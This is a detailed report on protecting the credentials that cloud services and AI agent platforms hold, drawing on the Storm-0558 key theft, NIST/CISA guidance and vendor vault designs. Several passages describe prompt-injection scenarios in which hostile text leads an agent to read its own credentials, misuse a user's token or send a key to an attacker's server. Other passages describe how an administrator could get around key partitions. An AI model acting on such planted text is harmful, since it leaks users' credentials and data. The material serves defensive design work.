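Microsoft's identity system used bearer tokens. The Board recommends binding tokens to a particular request or network session, and cites two cloud companies that rely on signed requests instead of bearer tokens.

Amazon Web Services gives each user or role its own secret key, which is never sent with a request. The customer's software derives a narrow-purpose signing key from the secret and signs each request with it. Someone who intercepts a signed request can at most repeat the same action. Oracle's cloud requires each customer to sign every request with its own key pair.

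For OAuth tokens, the Board recommends a standard called Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession (DPoP). If Ana's mail provider supported it, her agent platform would use it as follows:

1. The platform's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests an access token from the mail provider, it includes the public key and a short message signed with the private key, called a proof.
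3. The mail provider issues an access token that contains a fingerprint of the public key.
4. For each request to the mailbox, the software signs a new proof that states the web address, the type of request, the time and a unique number. The proof also contains a fingerprint of the token.
5. The mail provider checks the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint in the token, and confirms that the proof is recent and matches this request. It can also refuse a proof whose number it has already seen.

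A thief who copies only the access token can't complete step 4. Copying a proof too helps little, because each proof covers a single request and soon expires.

DPoP fails when a thief controls the machine that holds the private key. Special hardware can prevent software from copying the key, but the platform's programs must still be able to request signatures, so the thief's program on the same machine can request them too. The attacker's code at Klue could have done this. A thief could also sign proofs with future dates and use them elsewhere later, unless mail providers require each proof to include a value they have just sent. If the platform stores the private keys beside the tokens, a thief can copy both without controlling the machine.

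Bound tokens would have done little to stop Storm-0558, because a group that can forge tokens can bind them to its own key. They would have saved time during the investigation, since the Board reports that some victims and responders spent significant time looking for stolen bearer tokens. Bound tokens might also have hindered the group's 2021 intrusion, when it captured and replayed an engineer's login token, unless it replayed the token from the engineer's own computer.

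DPoP mainly protects a platform's access tokens. It does not bind a server application's refresh tokens to the DPoP key, because the application already has to authenticate when it uses them. Many applications authenticate with a shared secret, which an intruder may find near the tokens. Some services let an application sign with a private key instead, which the platform can keep in dedicated hardware. Signing with a hardware-held key is probably the most valuable form of binding for an agent platform. The platform needs only one key per service, even with millions of users, because that key protects all the refresh tokens from the service.

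Many outside services accept only bearer tokens, and a platform can't change this alone. For those services, it can request short-lived access tokens with narrow scopes. It can also keep the tokens inside one small program that attaches them to outgoing requests, so that the rest of its software never handles them. Where a service allows it, the platform can register the network addresses from which its tokens may be used. These measures make theft harder or less rewarding, but a thief who obtains a bearer token can still use it.

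### Separate keys and a shared check

One consumer key could sign tokens for every personal Microsoft account and, because of the flaw in Exchange, for work accounts too. The Board recommends tying keys to individual customers, and Auth0 already gives each customer organisation its own signing key. If Microsoft had split its consumer accounts into groups with separate keys, the stolen key would have given access to only one group's mailboxes.

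Separate customer keys limit the damage from a breach only if every service checks which customers a key covers. Exchange did not distinguish between consumer and work keys, so it probably wouldn't have distinguished between a thousand smaller keys either. Separate keys also require more administration. A provider that rotates keys monthly for 100,000 customers has to create 1.2 million keys a year, and each receiving service has to find the right one.

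A common authentication library makes separate keys effective by performing the same checks in every service. Microsoft used several libraries in 2023, which, according to the Board, made it harder to validate tokens correctly everywhere and complicated the repair. A shared library that rejected any token with a mismatched key would have protected the work mailboxes. A shared library is not enough if it omits the issuer check, as the one behind Exchange did.

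A common library also passes its flaws on to the applications that use it, as the login flaw in the MCP Python library showed. Moving old applications to a common library takes time, and the oldest are often the hardest to change. Dhavase advises companies with custom-built identity systems to take special care, because they may have written the checks themselves.

An agent platform can apply the same idea to its connectors by sending every request for a stored credential through one program. That program would check that the agent, the user and the credential all belong to the same customer before it attached the token. Developers wouldn't have to rewrite the check for each new connector, and the security team would have one place to inspect.

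### Keeping keys where intruders can't copy them

The Board recommends storing keys in isolation, using hardware security modules where feasible. These devices never release the key. If Microsoft's leading hypothesis is right, the 2016 key left the signing system in a copy of a program's memory. A hardware module would have kept the key out of that memory, but an intruder who controlled the signing system could still have requested signatures, as happened at DigiNotar.

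The Board accepts that traditional hardware modules may not be practical at some scales, because each signature requires a request to the device and a large provider signs an enormous number of tokens. It still wants providers to keep keys in a separate system that releases them as rarely as possible. Galluzzo, the NIST co-author, says in Fierce Network's article that companies should also make sure no copies of a signing key are left in unsecured storage, and should destroy keys after rotating them out of use.

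Isolation works best when providers also record who used each key. Microsoft couldn't determine how or when the group stole its key, so the Board also recommends logging all access to signing keys. Providers should keep these logs while the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, and some of the most valuable logs for ten years or more.

An agent platform has to take mailbox tokens out of storage for each use, but it can keep a master key inside a hardware module. The platform encrypts the tokens with ordinary keys, has the module encrypt those keys with the master key, and stores only the encrypted versions of both. When a connector needs a user's token, the module decrypts the relevant key, and the connector uses that key to decrypt the token. Someone who steals only the database cannot read the tokens.

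### Dividing 20 million tokens into 1,000 partitions

The damage from one stolen key depends on how many tokens that key encrypts. The platform from the earlier example, with 5 million users and 20 million refresh tokens, could encrypt all the tokens with one key, or divide the users into 1,000 partitions of 5,000 and give each partition its own key. An intruder who copies the whole encrypted database and obtains one key could decrypt all 20 million tokens in the first design, but only 20,000 on average in the second.

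| | One key for everything | 1,000 partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the intruder can read | 20 million | 20,000 |
| Users affected | 5 million | 5,000 |
| Time to cancel the tokens at 500 a second | About 11 hours | 40 seconds |

Partitioning tokens across 1,000 keys reduces the damage from one stolen key by a factor of 1,000, but it does not make theft less likely. If each key were as likely to leak as the single key it replaced, the platform would on average lose 1,000 times as many keys, and each would expose a thousandth of the tokens. The average loss would be the same, but it would come in small incidents that the platform could repair in an afternoon, and the chance of losing everything at once would be tiny.

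This reasoning assumes the keys leak independently. If one program can use all 1,000 keys, an intruder who takes over that program can read every token, and the partitions add almost no protection. Each partition therefore needs its own connector program, with permission to use only its own key. An intruder would then have to break into the partitions one at a time, which takes longer and creates more chances for someone to notice. At half an hour per partition, an intruder could read 400,000 tokens, or 2% of the total, in ten hours.

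The platform also has to decide which tokens to group under each key. If it groups them by user, a stolen key exposes everything that 5,000 people have connected. If it groups them by service, a stolen key might expose 20,000 people's mailboxes but none of their files or calendars. More people are affected, but each loses less, and the platform needs only one service provider's help to cancel the tokens. For business customers, a key for each company is often better, because the platform can then tell a company whether the theft affected it. These groups will vary greatly in size, and a very large company may need several keys.

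Partitioning doesn't affect prompt injection, which doesn't require anyone's key.

### What an administrator could still reach

An intruder with administrator rights can get around the partitions in several ways:

- An administrator of the key system can grant their own account permission to use all 1,000 keys, and then decrypt the whole database.
- An administrator who controls software releases can add code to every connector program. As at Klue, the code can read tokens as the programs use them. Connections that nobody uses would stay unread, but those of active users would be exposed within a day or so.
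- An administrator who can act as any user can instruct that user's agent, and doesn't need the tokens at all.
- An administrator of the logging system can switch off alerts or delete records, if nobody has stored copies elsewhere.

The platform can give these rights to different people and require a second person to approve the most dangerous actions. It can also release new connector code to only 10 of the 1,000 partitions for the first day, so that malicious code noticed during that day will have reached at most 200,000 tokens.

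Limiting how fast the key system decrypts tokens would slow down a bulk theft. If the limit were 2 million tokens an hour across all partitions, reading all 20 million would take at least ten hours. The limit would not help if the same administrator could raise it.

These controls make a single stolen administrator account less useful. They can't protect the tokens from someone who controls all three of key management, software releases and logging, because the platform must be able to use its users' tokens, and that person can do whatever the platform can.

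### The NIST and CISA guidance of September 2026

US government advice now covers many of the Board's measures. Wiley Connect's *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services* traces the advice to a January 2025 executive order, which told NIST to write guidelines for protecting cloud providers' access tokens and keys. A June 2025 order kept that instruction. NIST (2026) announced the final guidelines on 15 September 2026, after receiving nearly 250 public comments on the draft.

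*CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the main requirements. "Impact" here refers to the US government's ranking of systems by the harm a breach could cause.

| Subject | What NIST and CISA ask for |
|---|---|
| Token lifetime | Access and identity tokens last an hour at most, and services reject expired ones |
| Key rotation | At least every 90 days for high-impact systems, and within a year for others |
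| Key storage | For moderate and high impact, hardware-backed or isolated storage, with no lasting copy on the machines that use the keys |
| Signing | For high impact, inside an isolated environment |
| Key scope | The narrowest sensible range, and no key from outside a federally authorised environment may sign tokens inside it |
| Audience | Every token names the service it is for, and services reject tokens that don't |
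| Logs | No tokens, or personal data from tokens, in logs |

The rotation rule is looser than the Board's monthly example, but even a one-year limit would have retired Microsoft's 2016 key long before 2021. The rule on key scope applies directly to Storm-0558, because the group used a consumer key to enter government mailboxes. If Okta's customers and staff had also followed the logging rule for browser recordings, it would have kept live tokens out of Okta's support records.

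NIST and CISA divide security work between cloud providers and their customers. According to Pogorelec, providers should secure their identity systems and signing keys, issue tokens safely and give customers security features and settings. Customers should configure the services they use, manage access policies, review permissions and use the available controls. An agent platform has both roles because it issues login tokens to its users and is a customer of the cloud company that hosts it.

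The guidance is voluntary, and Galluzzo told Pogorelec that private companies can use it as well as the government. It mainly covers tokens that an issuer signs with a private key and others verify with a public one. Refresh tokens, the stored credentials that matter most on an agent platform, are mostly outside its scope because many are long random strings that only the issuer can interpret. The one-hour limit doesn't cover them either, since it applies to access and identity tokens.

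Mascellino reports that the guidance applies to AI agents when they use signed tokens, but does not cover the wider risks of giving agents access. NIST and CISA are still writing guidelines on those risks. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, is the second post in a NIST series on agent identity, authentication and authorisation.

### How far Microsoft has carried out its reforms

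Microsoft began its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023. Its published objectives cover five of the Board's eight measures:

| The Board's measure | Microsoft's reported progress |
|---|---|
| Stateful tokens | Standardised validation in place, with "high coverage for critical tokens" (November 2025) |
| Automatic rotation | In place for the keys that sign access tokens, for both personal and work accounts (September 2024) |
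| Isolated key storage | The same keys moved to hardware modules and protected areas of Windows (September 2024), and about 95% of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens moved to confidential computing (November 2025) |
| Separate keys | Many types of key divided up, with limits on the scope of sensitive ones (November 2025) |
| Common libraries | More than 94% of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft checked by its standard software (November 2025), up from 90% in April |

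The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) reports that Microsoft had moved the signing service for personal accounts to confidential virtual machines by April 2025. None of Microsoft's seven objectives for protecting identities and secrets mentions bound tokens, linkable tokens or hidden markers, though Microsoft may be working on these under other names.

Microsoft has also reduced the number of credentials that could let an intruder move between separate parts of its systems. It had isolated about 94% of them by April 2025 and 98% by that November, and reported 98.7% in July 2026. It also shut down 1.4 million unused applications, removing the kind of forgotten access that Klue left active.

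Overall progress has been slower. In April 2025, five of the programme's 28 objectives were near completion and 11 had made significant progress, according to SecurityWeek. Fifteen months later, Microsoft reported that three had reached their target, three were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress. The number with at least significant progress thus rose from 16 to 18, though the two counts may not be exactly comparable because Microsoft sometimes changes its objectives.

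High percentages can also give a false sense of safety. The 94% figure covers tokens in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for an application that checks tokens badly, even if few people use it. The flaw that Mollema reported in July 2025 was in an old interface for reading organisations' directories. The last systems a programme reaches may therefore be the most dangerous, especially if they are old and hard to change.

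These are Microsoft's own figures. The Board recommended that CISA check each year which security measures the major cloud companies use and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. This would let customers compare the companies better than separate progress reports do, because each company chooses what to measure in its own report.

### What a smaller platform can afford

The Board's strongest argument on cost is that at least one major cloud company already uses each measure. That shows the measures are technically possible, but the examples are Google, Amazon and Oracle, which have huge engineering teams. A start-up with a dozen engineers can't rebuild its identity system as Google did. The Board allows for this by asking companies to adopt the measures "or their equivalents" and to choose according to the threats they face.

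Smaller platforms can rent isolated key storage from cloud companies instead of buying hardware modules. If each key cost a dollar a month, 1,000 partition keys would cost $1,000 a month, a small sum for a platform with 5 million users. A start-up with 2,000 users could manage with far fewer partitions.

The engineers' time is probably the larger expense. Someone has to separate the connector programs, test key rotation and respond to false alarms from decoys, which leaves less time for features that users can see. The Board recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until they had made substantial improvements.

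A small agent platform is best off starting with its store of outside tokens. Separate keys would have limited the damage from a copied database, and cancelling unused connections takes little effort and leaves less to steal. Protecting the login system comes next. The platform can hand much of that work to an established identity provider, but it then depends on that provider's security. Binding tokens can wait where a service doesn't yet support it. Where a service already accepts a private key, the platform should sign with one, because stolen refresh tokens would then be useless without that key.

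## How AI providers store and restrict agent credentials today

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each publish documentation on how they handle agent credentials. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) and Anthropic's connector documentation cover assistants that people use directly. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* and Microsoft's pages on Foundry, its service for building agents, cover agents that customers build and run on those companies' clouds.

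### What the four companies publish

In the table, "not stated" means that the documentation discussed here gives no answer.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT apps) | Anthropic (Claude connectors) | Google (agents on Google Cloud) | Microsoft (agents on Foundry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the company keeps tokens | Encrypted storage, with keys in Azure Key Vault | Encrypted token vault | Google-managed vault | API keys in project settings; users' tokens not stated |
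| Whether the model or its sandbox can read them | Model cannot; sandbox not stated | Not stated | Agent's software receives them; model not stated | Agent cannot see stored API keys; users' tokens not stated |
| Scopes requested | Vary by app; the consent screen lists them | Those the connector lists as required, or else those its login service publishes | Not stated | Not stated |
| How long grants last | Until an event such as disconnection; no maximum stated | Until the user disconnects; no maximum stated | Not stated | User consents once; duration not stated |
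| What administrators can limit | Apps, actions, approval prompts and some inputs | Connectors, roles and scopes | Resources that each agent can reach | Each agent's roles and access rules |
| Logs that customers receive | App requests and responses, on Enterprise and Edu plans | Not stated | Actions, naming both agent and user | Each agent's sign-ins |

OpenAI gives the most detail on storage. Its platform encrypts refresh tokens and uses them to get short-lived access tokens as needed. It keeps each access token in memory during the request and, apart from some brief caching, discards it almost immediately afterwards. This protects tokens if an attacker copies the database, but not if the attacker controls the connector software using them, as happened at Klue.

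How much access a Claude user grants through a connector can depend on the connector's developer. Claude requests the scopes that the developer has listed as required. If the developer has listed none, Claude requests those that the connector's login service publishes, which Anthropic warns may be broader than the connector needs.

Anthropic deletes its copy of a token when the user disconnects a connector, but doesn't state that it also asks the outside service to cancel the token. The user can cancel it in that service's settings. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states a maximum age for unused connections. Context.ai still held such connections when it was retiring its product.

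OpenAI describes the widest set of controls for administrators. Administrators can choose which employees may use an app and whether it can only read or also make changes. They can also restrict the inputs to an action, for example by letting an agent send email only to approved domains. That email restriction would have stopped Ana's agent from leaking the competitors' prices to a supplier, but it would also have stopped the agent from answering suppliers at all.

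According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, apps are on by default for Business customers, while new Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set. Enterprise customers can claim their email domain so employees can't connect the company's SharePoint files to personal ChatGPT accounts. A similar setting limits supported apps to approved workspaces, but OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* notes that the setting doesn't automatically end existing connections. OpenAI can enforce these rules only in its own products, so they wouldn't have stopped the Vercel employee from connecting a work account to Context.ai.

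OpenAI's logs contain the request sent to the app and the items the app returned, and OpenAI aims to deliver 99% of entries within half an hour. It keeps the files for 30 days, so a customer investigating an intrusion as long as the one at Salesloft would need to have downloaded the earlier files before they expired. OpenAI advises customers to confirm which apps the logs cover before relying on them.

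Google's *Agent Identity Auth Manager for ADK* describes a way to view and audit access to credentials stored in Google's vault. This kind of log helped Vercel find more affected accounts. The other providers don't describe such a record for their customers. Google's vault is still a preview release.

### A tool call through Anthropic's vault

Anthropic documents one credential store in enough detail to trace a token through it. The store is part of Managed Agents, a service other companies use to run agents based on Claude. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that in the original design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials. To steal them, an attacker only had to use prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment. Narrower tokens would have reduced the harm, but Anthropic did not want to rely on assumptions about what an increasingly capable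 model could do with a limited token. It therefore moved the credentials out of the sandbox, the isolated environment where Claude's code runs.

Suppose a small company builds a scheduling assistant on Managed Agents, and Ana connects her account on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* and the engineering article describe these steps:

1. The company creates a vault for Ana. It stores her Slack access token and refresh token there, along with the address of Slack's MCP server and the address for renewing the access token.
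2. When Ana gives the assistant a task, the company starts a session that refers to her vault.
3. Claude decides to search her messages and writes an instruction for the Slack connector.
4. The instruction goes to a proxy, a program that stands between the agent and outside services. It arrives with a token that identifies only the session.
5. The proxy fetches the credential in Ana's vault that matches the address of Slack's server. If the access token has expired, Anthropic uses the refresh token to renew it.
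6. The proxy sends the request to Slack with the access token attached, and the result goes back to Claude.

Some command-line tools expect to find a key in the settings of the machine they run on. For these tools, the sandbox contains a placeholder, which Anthropic's system replaces with the real key when a request leaves the sandbox.

This design protects well against token theft through prompt injection, because Claude can't reveal a secret it has never received. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents*, an outside examination, found that vault secrets never entered the sandbox and that three independent layers stopped sandboxed code from bypassing the proxy.

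The vault also makes it hard to send a token to the wrong place, a kind of misdirection that was possible with the MCP Python library. The proxy uses Ana's Slack token only for the server address stored with it, and nobody can change the renewal address after creating the credential. Anthropic's interface never returns the stored secrets, so someone who stole the company's Anthropic key couldn't download them. But that thief could probably start a session with Ana's vault and have an agent read her messages.

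The vault doesn't stop an agent from misusing its access, because the proxy attaches Ana's token to any request the agent makes to Slack's server, even if a planted sentence caused the request.

Careless settings can also defeat the placeholder. A customer can limit each key to a list of hosts or leave it unrestricted. Anthropic's *Credentials* warns that only the sandbox's general network policy limits where an unrestricted key can go, and Pluto Security found that this policy allows all destinations by default. If both settings are open, an attacker might use hostile text to make the agent send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and Anthropic's system would replace it with the real key on the way out. Listing the permitted hosts for each key prevents this.

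Some credentials still reach the sandbox. If a program there exchanges its stored key for a temporary token, the token comes back in readable form, so Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange elsewhere and store the token in the vault. For code repositories, Anthropic uses the repository's access token to copy the code into the sandbox and puts the token in the settings of Git, the program that manages the code. Anthropic writes that the agent never handles this token, and hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* accepts that code in the sandbox can't reach it. But programs on the same machine can normally read Git's settings, so keeping the token out of reach depends on some further protection that neither source describes.

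The placeholder method also doesn't work on its own with signed requests, which the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended as one alternative to bearer tokens. A program can't calculate a valid signature from a placeholder, so the proxy has to sign the request instead. Anthropic's proxy does this for AWS in Claude Tag, its agent for Slack channels.

According to Google Cloud's *Auth manager overview*, Google's vault returns the credential to the agent's software, which attaches it to the request. This keeps keys out of the developer's code and database. But an attacker who can run code inside the agent's program could probably read the credential, whereas at Anthropic the attacker would have to reach the proxy or the vault.

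An intruder who reached the proxy or the vault could read tokens for users at many companies. The same risk exists at any platform whose software has to use such tokens.

### Tokens meant for one MCP server

The MCP authorisation specification limits where a token works, using the same audience check that protects ordinary sign-in. When an agent platform contacts a protected MCP server without a token, the server refuses the request and returns the address of a short public document that describes how to log in. The specification requires every MCP server reached over the web to publish this document (Microsoft, 2026). The platform then requests a token, naming the server it wants to use in the resource parameter, and the login service issues a token for that server alone.

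The server must reject any token that the login service issued for a different service. It also must not forward an agent's token to another service, and if it needs data from a third company, it must obtain a separate token. These rules prevent the abuse in the earlier example, in which the operator of a lunch-ordering site used Ana's token to enter the payroll system.

The rules don't bind a token to its holder, so a thief who copies Ana's payroll token can still use it at the payroll server. OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT presents these tokens as bearer credentials. As a partial remedy, ChatGPT can identify itself with a certificate when it connects to custom MCP servers. A server that requires the certificate would reject a copied token sent from the thief's own computer, but each server's owner has to turn this check on.

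The audience rule also depends on other companies' software. WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026) warns developers of MCP servers that some employers' identity providers can't pass on the resource parameter. It advises them to accept requests without the parameter and use it when present, so some tokens will reach servers without this protection.

### Agents with identities of their own

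When an agent works for a whole team, it isn't obvious whose credentials it should use. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic therefore let agents have their own identities, with separate permissions and records.

In Entra ID, an agent identity has no password or key of its own. Microsoft's *Agent identities* explains that a parent object called a blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for the identities created from it. Microsoft issues those tokens only in the customer's own tenant, which addresses the kind of cross-tenant access that Mollema found in 2025. Anyone who holds the blueprint's credentials can presumably obtain tokens for all its agents, so those credentials need the most protection.

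Microsoft also refuses to give agents some of its broadest permissions, such as reading every chat in an organisation. But Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that customers can set permissions in several places, including the blueprint and the individual identity. An administrator who checks only one could underestimate what an agent can do.

Fewer of administrators' access rules apply to agents than to people. Microsoft applies the rules whenever Entra ID issues or renews an agent's token, and an organisation can block agents that Microsoft rates as high-risk. However, according to a post on Microsoft Tech Community, rules about devices, locations and repeated logins don't apply to agents. A company therefore can't use these rules to limit agent logins to approved network addresses, even though network addresses were among the best clues in the Drift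 and Klue thefts.

Google gives each agent a unique name and a certificate that it replaces within 24 hours. It binds access tokens for its own cloud to that certificate, so a copied token should not work elsewhere. Deleting an agent leaves its old permissions on the customer's lists until the customer removes them by hand. These leftover permissions are less dangerous than Klue's abandoned credential, because a replacement agent gets a new name and can't use them.

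Anthropic's Claude Tag can prove its identity to a customer's systems without a stored secret. According to Anthropic's *Federated cloud access*, the company signs a token that names the customer's organisation, the agent and the destination, and the token expires after ten minutes. The customer's system checks the token and determines what the agent may do. Removing the connection stops new requests within about a minute, but temporary AWS credentials Claude has already obtained can last for an hour.

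Customers must check the organisation's name in a token as well as the signature, because another customer's token could pass every other check. All Claude Tag customers' tokens come from the same issuer, and all tokens for AWS have the same audience. Exchange omitted a similar check in 2023. Anthropic's console tests whether a customer's gateway, a program that checks requests to its internal systems, rejects outsiders' tokens. Customers who connect AWS, Google Cloud or their own login service have to test this themselves.

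This arrangement replaces many stored secrets with Anthropic's signing key, which makes that key more important. A thief who obtained it could forge tokens for any customer that trusts it, despite the ten-minute limit. In this product, Anthropic issues identities that other companies accept, so the lessons of Storm-0558 apply almost unchanged.

Giving an agent its own accounts also changes who can use its access. In a shared Slack channel, Claude Tag uses accounts that an administrator has set up, and everyone in the channel gets the same abilities. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* argues that, with no personal credentials involved, a shared channel can't expose someone's private documents. (Anthropic's documentation also lets a user approve their own connectors for a task in a channel.)

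Oasis Security's *Claude Tag* warns that an invitation to a Slack channel now grants access to company systems. In its example, an employee who joins a channel can ask Claude about source code that she has no permission to open herself. Oasis sells tools for managing AI agents' accounts, but Anthropic's own description confirms that access depends on the channel. A company can limit the problem by connecting sensitive systems only to small private channels and disconnecting them when a project ends.

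### Connections that an employer approves

Okta's Cross App Access also lets an employer approve connections centrally while each employee keeps their own permissions. MCP has adopted it as an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes the first implementation.

Suppose Ana's employer uses Okta and has approved a connector to Asana, a project management tool. When Ana signs in to Claude through Okta, Claude can get a signed statement from Okta of who she is and which service she may use. Claude presents the statement to Asana's login service, which returns an access token. Ana doesn't see a consent screen and can't choose "Allow All".

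Asana has to keep a list of the identity providers each customer uses. Otherwise another company could have its own identity provider sign a statement about Ana, and a correct signature would be enough to get in. WorkOS stresses that a login service must reject statements from any provider that isn't on that customer's list.

Central approval makes it easier to cut off an employee who leaves. Once Okta removes her account, Claude can't get new statements, and her access to Asana lasts only until the current token expires. Renewal requires nothing from her, so Asana can issue short-lived tokens without inconveniencing her. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* makes clear that Anthropic doesn't set token lifetimes, so an employer has to ask each connected service how long its tokens last.

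WorkOS reports that Claude holds a refresh token from the identity provider, which lets it request new statements while the employee is away. That token could be more valuable to a thief than a token for one service, because it can be used to reach every connector the employer has approved for the employee. But the employer can cancel it in one place, while Drift's customers depended on Salesforce, Google and others to cancel theirs.

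The employer also has to block other ways of connecting. By default, employees can still add personal connectors. Ordinary browser sign-in can stay on as a fallback, which lets people keep working during an Okta fault but also lets them connect without Okta's approval. An administrator can require that a connector use only the identity provider.

Adoption grew quickly during 2026 from a small base:

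- Anthropic's test version supported seven connectors. When Anthropic released the feature to all Team and Enterprise customers on 24 August, it added Datadog, Notion and Slack, according to WorkOS.
- HubSpot, Ramp and Webflow were among the early customers, and Ramp connected 2,000 employees.
- Microsoft's programming editor, VS Code, gained a preview of the same method in June.
- Supabase, which hosts databases, made it available on its Team and Enterprise plans, as Kilic and gregnr (2026), in *Enterprise-managed auth for the Supabase MCP server*, announced.

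In August, Okta was still the only identity provider that Claude supported for this. The underlying method is not yet a finished internet standard. Parecki (2026), one of its designers, wrote in June that an Internet Engineering Task Force working group was standardising it. The ten connectors are a tiny share of the thousands of apps that agents can use. Most connections still rely on individual consent, and the new method has no benefit for MCP servers that require no login.

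### Who should hold the credentials

Agent platform companies favour keeping credentials in one place. Google says its central vault saves developers from writing secrets into code or building their own databases to store them. Microsoft (2026) says Foundry can apply security rules to every tool call without relying on each agent's code, because it handles all the calls. A large provider can also afford specialist staff and dedicated key hardware that most of its customers can't.

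Arcade (2026), which sells software that connects agents to other services, argues that the breach at Context.ai shows the danger of such stores, especially since agent platforms don't know in advance what users will ask for and so tend to request broad scopes. Arcade recommends narrower scopes for each tool and lets customers run its software in their own cloud, so that a breach there affects only that customer. Arcade also stores tokens itself, and acknowledges that its design doesn't make its own central systems invulnerable.

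Credentials can also stay on the user's computer. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, keeps the real key on the user's machine outside the agent's sandbox and adds it to outgoing requests. Anthropic's Desktop Extensions also store credentials on the device.

The recorded thefts partly support both arguments. Context.ai, Klue and Salesloft each lost many customers' tokens in a single intrusion, which is consistent with Arcade's argument. All three were much smaller than Microsoft or Google, which fits the claim that large providers protect their stores better. But the large AI providers haven't held such tokens for long, and the lack of recorded thefts doesn't rule out one that went unnoticed. Microsoft also had a signing key stolen despite its size.

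Customers have not reliably protected secrets either. Most of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian retested still worked years later, and even Cloudflare failed to replace four credentials after the Okta breach. Infostealers also steal AI services' tokens from customers' computers. However, keeping AI keys only on their own machines protected some OpenCode users in October.

Suppose 5 million people use an agent and keep their credentials on their own computers, and each year thieves steal the credentials from one in 1,000 of those computers. An average of 5,000 people would lose their credentials each year. Storing all 5 million sets centrally would expose fewer people on average only if the yearly chance of losing the whole store were below one in 1,000. If the provider divided the store so that a break-in exposed just 2% of users, or 100,000 people, central storage would expose fewer people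 on average as long as the yearly chance of a break-in were below one in 20.

These rates are invented, and the comparison makes the central store look better than it is. A thief who infects someone's computer can also steal their login session at the platform, so a central store adds a new risk without removing the old one. The average also doesn't reflect that a breach of an undivided store would affect everyone on the same day.

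Customers who run the software themselves can still share risks. The SolarWinds victims ran their own identity servers, but attackers got in through a shared supplier's updates, and LiteLLM's malicious package spread to its users in a similar way. Qubole's customers didn't need a central token store, but anyone who stole Qubole's credentials could still enter their AWS accounts.

Large providers have an advantage in recovering from a breach only when they control the affected service, as Microsoft did in 2023. An AI provider that loses users' mailbox tokens still depends on the mail providers to recover.

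Some arrangements split the handling of credentials between provider and customer. A company can run a gateway that accepts Claude Tag's ten-minute tokens and adds the company's own credentials, which never leave its systems. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, customers can run the sandboxes themselves and connect agents to private MCP servers without opening those servers to the internet. OpenAI lets large customers hold the master keys that encrypt their stored data and revoke OpenAI's access to those keys. Revoking access would make the stored copies of tokens unreadable, but it would not protect any that a thief had already decrypted.

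A gateway suits an employer with security staff to maintain it and check its logs, but few individuals could run one. Keeping the tokens on Ana's laptop would protect her from a breach at the platform, but her agent couldn't work while the laptop was off, and round-the-clock work is a main selling point of agents such as OpenAI's dots. Most people who want an always-on agent will have to leave their credentials with a provider. Their risk depends heavily on how the provider divides its credential store, and neither OpenAI's whitepaper nor Anthropic's connector documentation gives the number of users whose tokens a single key or program can read.

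## What companies disclosed, and when

People usually learn of a theft from the provider that holds their credentials, so their response depends on what it announces. The table rates five companies' disclosures on speed, accuracy, completeness and usefulness to victims. Speed is the number of days from the company's first warning to its first public notice.

| Company | Speed | Accuracy | Completeness | Usefulness to victims |
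|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 25 days | Gave an unsupported account of the key theft and corrected it six months later | Did not explain what else the stolen key could open | Published technical details, but some victims took its warnings for spam |
| Okta | 21 days | First count of affected customers was far too low | Published the probable cause two weeks after the first notice | Published the intruder's network addresses |
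| Context.ai | At least 19 days | Missed the token theft at first | No number of users and no exact date for the intrusion | Says it told affected users what to do |
| Vercel | Unknown | Found more victims as it widened its search | No totals and no start date | Published the compromised application's identifier |
| WorkOS | 3 days | First pointed towards malicious hackers, then identified a researcher's stray test | Listed the kinds of data taken, and the causes within a week | Warned of phishing |

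WorkOS published early and corrected itself quickly. One report linked in its first bulletin described a hacking group's global campaign, so readers could reasonably have suspected such a group of taking the data. The mistaken hint probably did little harm, because the bulletin's phishing warning was good advice regardless of who was responsible.

### Microsoft's explanation of the stolen key

Microsoft first wrote publicly about Storm-0558 on 11 July 2023. It named the US Commerce Department as a victim without warning the department, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Microsoft also said it had notified all affected customers, although it was still sending notices to people in Britain on 14 July. CISA found that Microsoft's public statements did not make clear what else the stolen key allowed, or whether Storm-0558 could have reached other keys.

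On 6 September Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation of how the group had obtained the key. In April 2021 a system that signed consumer tokens had crashed and saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump. A software fault had left the key in the dump, and staff had moved the dump to the debugging environment that the compromised engineer's account could reach. Microsoft declared its technical investigation concluded and marked the faults as corrected.

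In the post, Microsoft admitted that it had no log of the theft. As The Stack points out, this suggested that Microsoft did have evidence of the crash dump and of the key being in it. In fact, Microsoft had not found any crash dump containing the key.

Microsoft realised soon after publishing the post that it was inaccurate. In November 2023 it told the Board so, and said it had not decided whether to update the post. When the Board asked again in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. It published a correction on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the Board's report.

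Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". The best argument for this view is Microsoft's correction, which reported no additional victims, no change to its advice and nothing further for customers to do. The Board disagreed because customers had relied on the post to judge their own risk, and the post had left them believing that Microsoft had found and closed the weakness.

The Board has the better argument. Although the error made no difference to customers who only wanted to know which settings to change, it left government departments with the wrong explanation for six months, which mattered if they were deciding whether to keep sensitive mail with Microsoft.

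### Okta's count of affected customers

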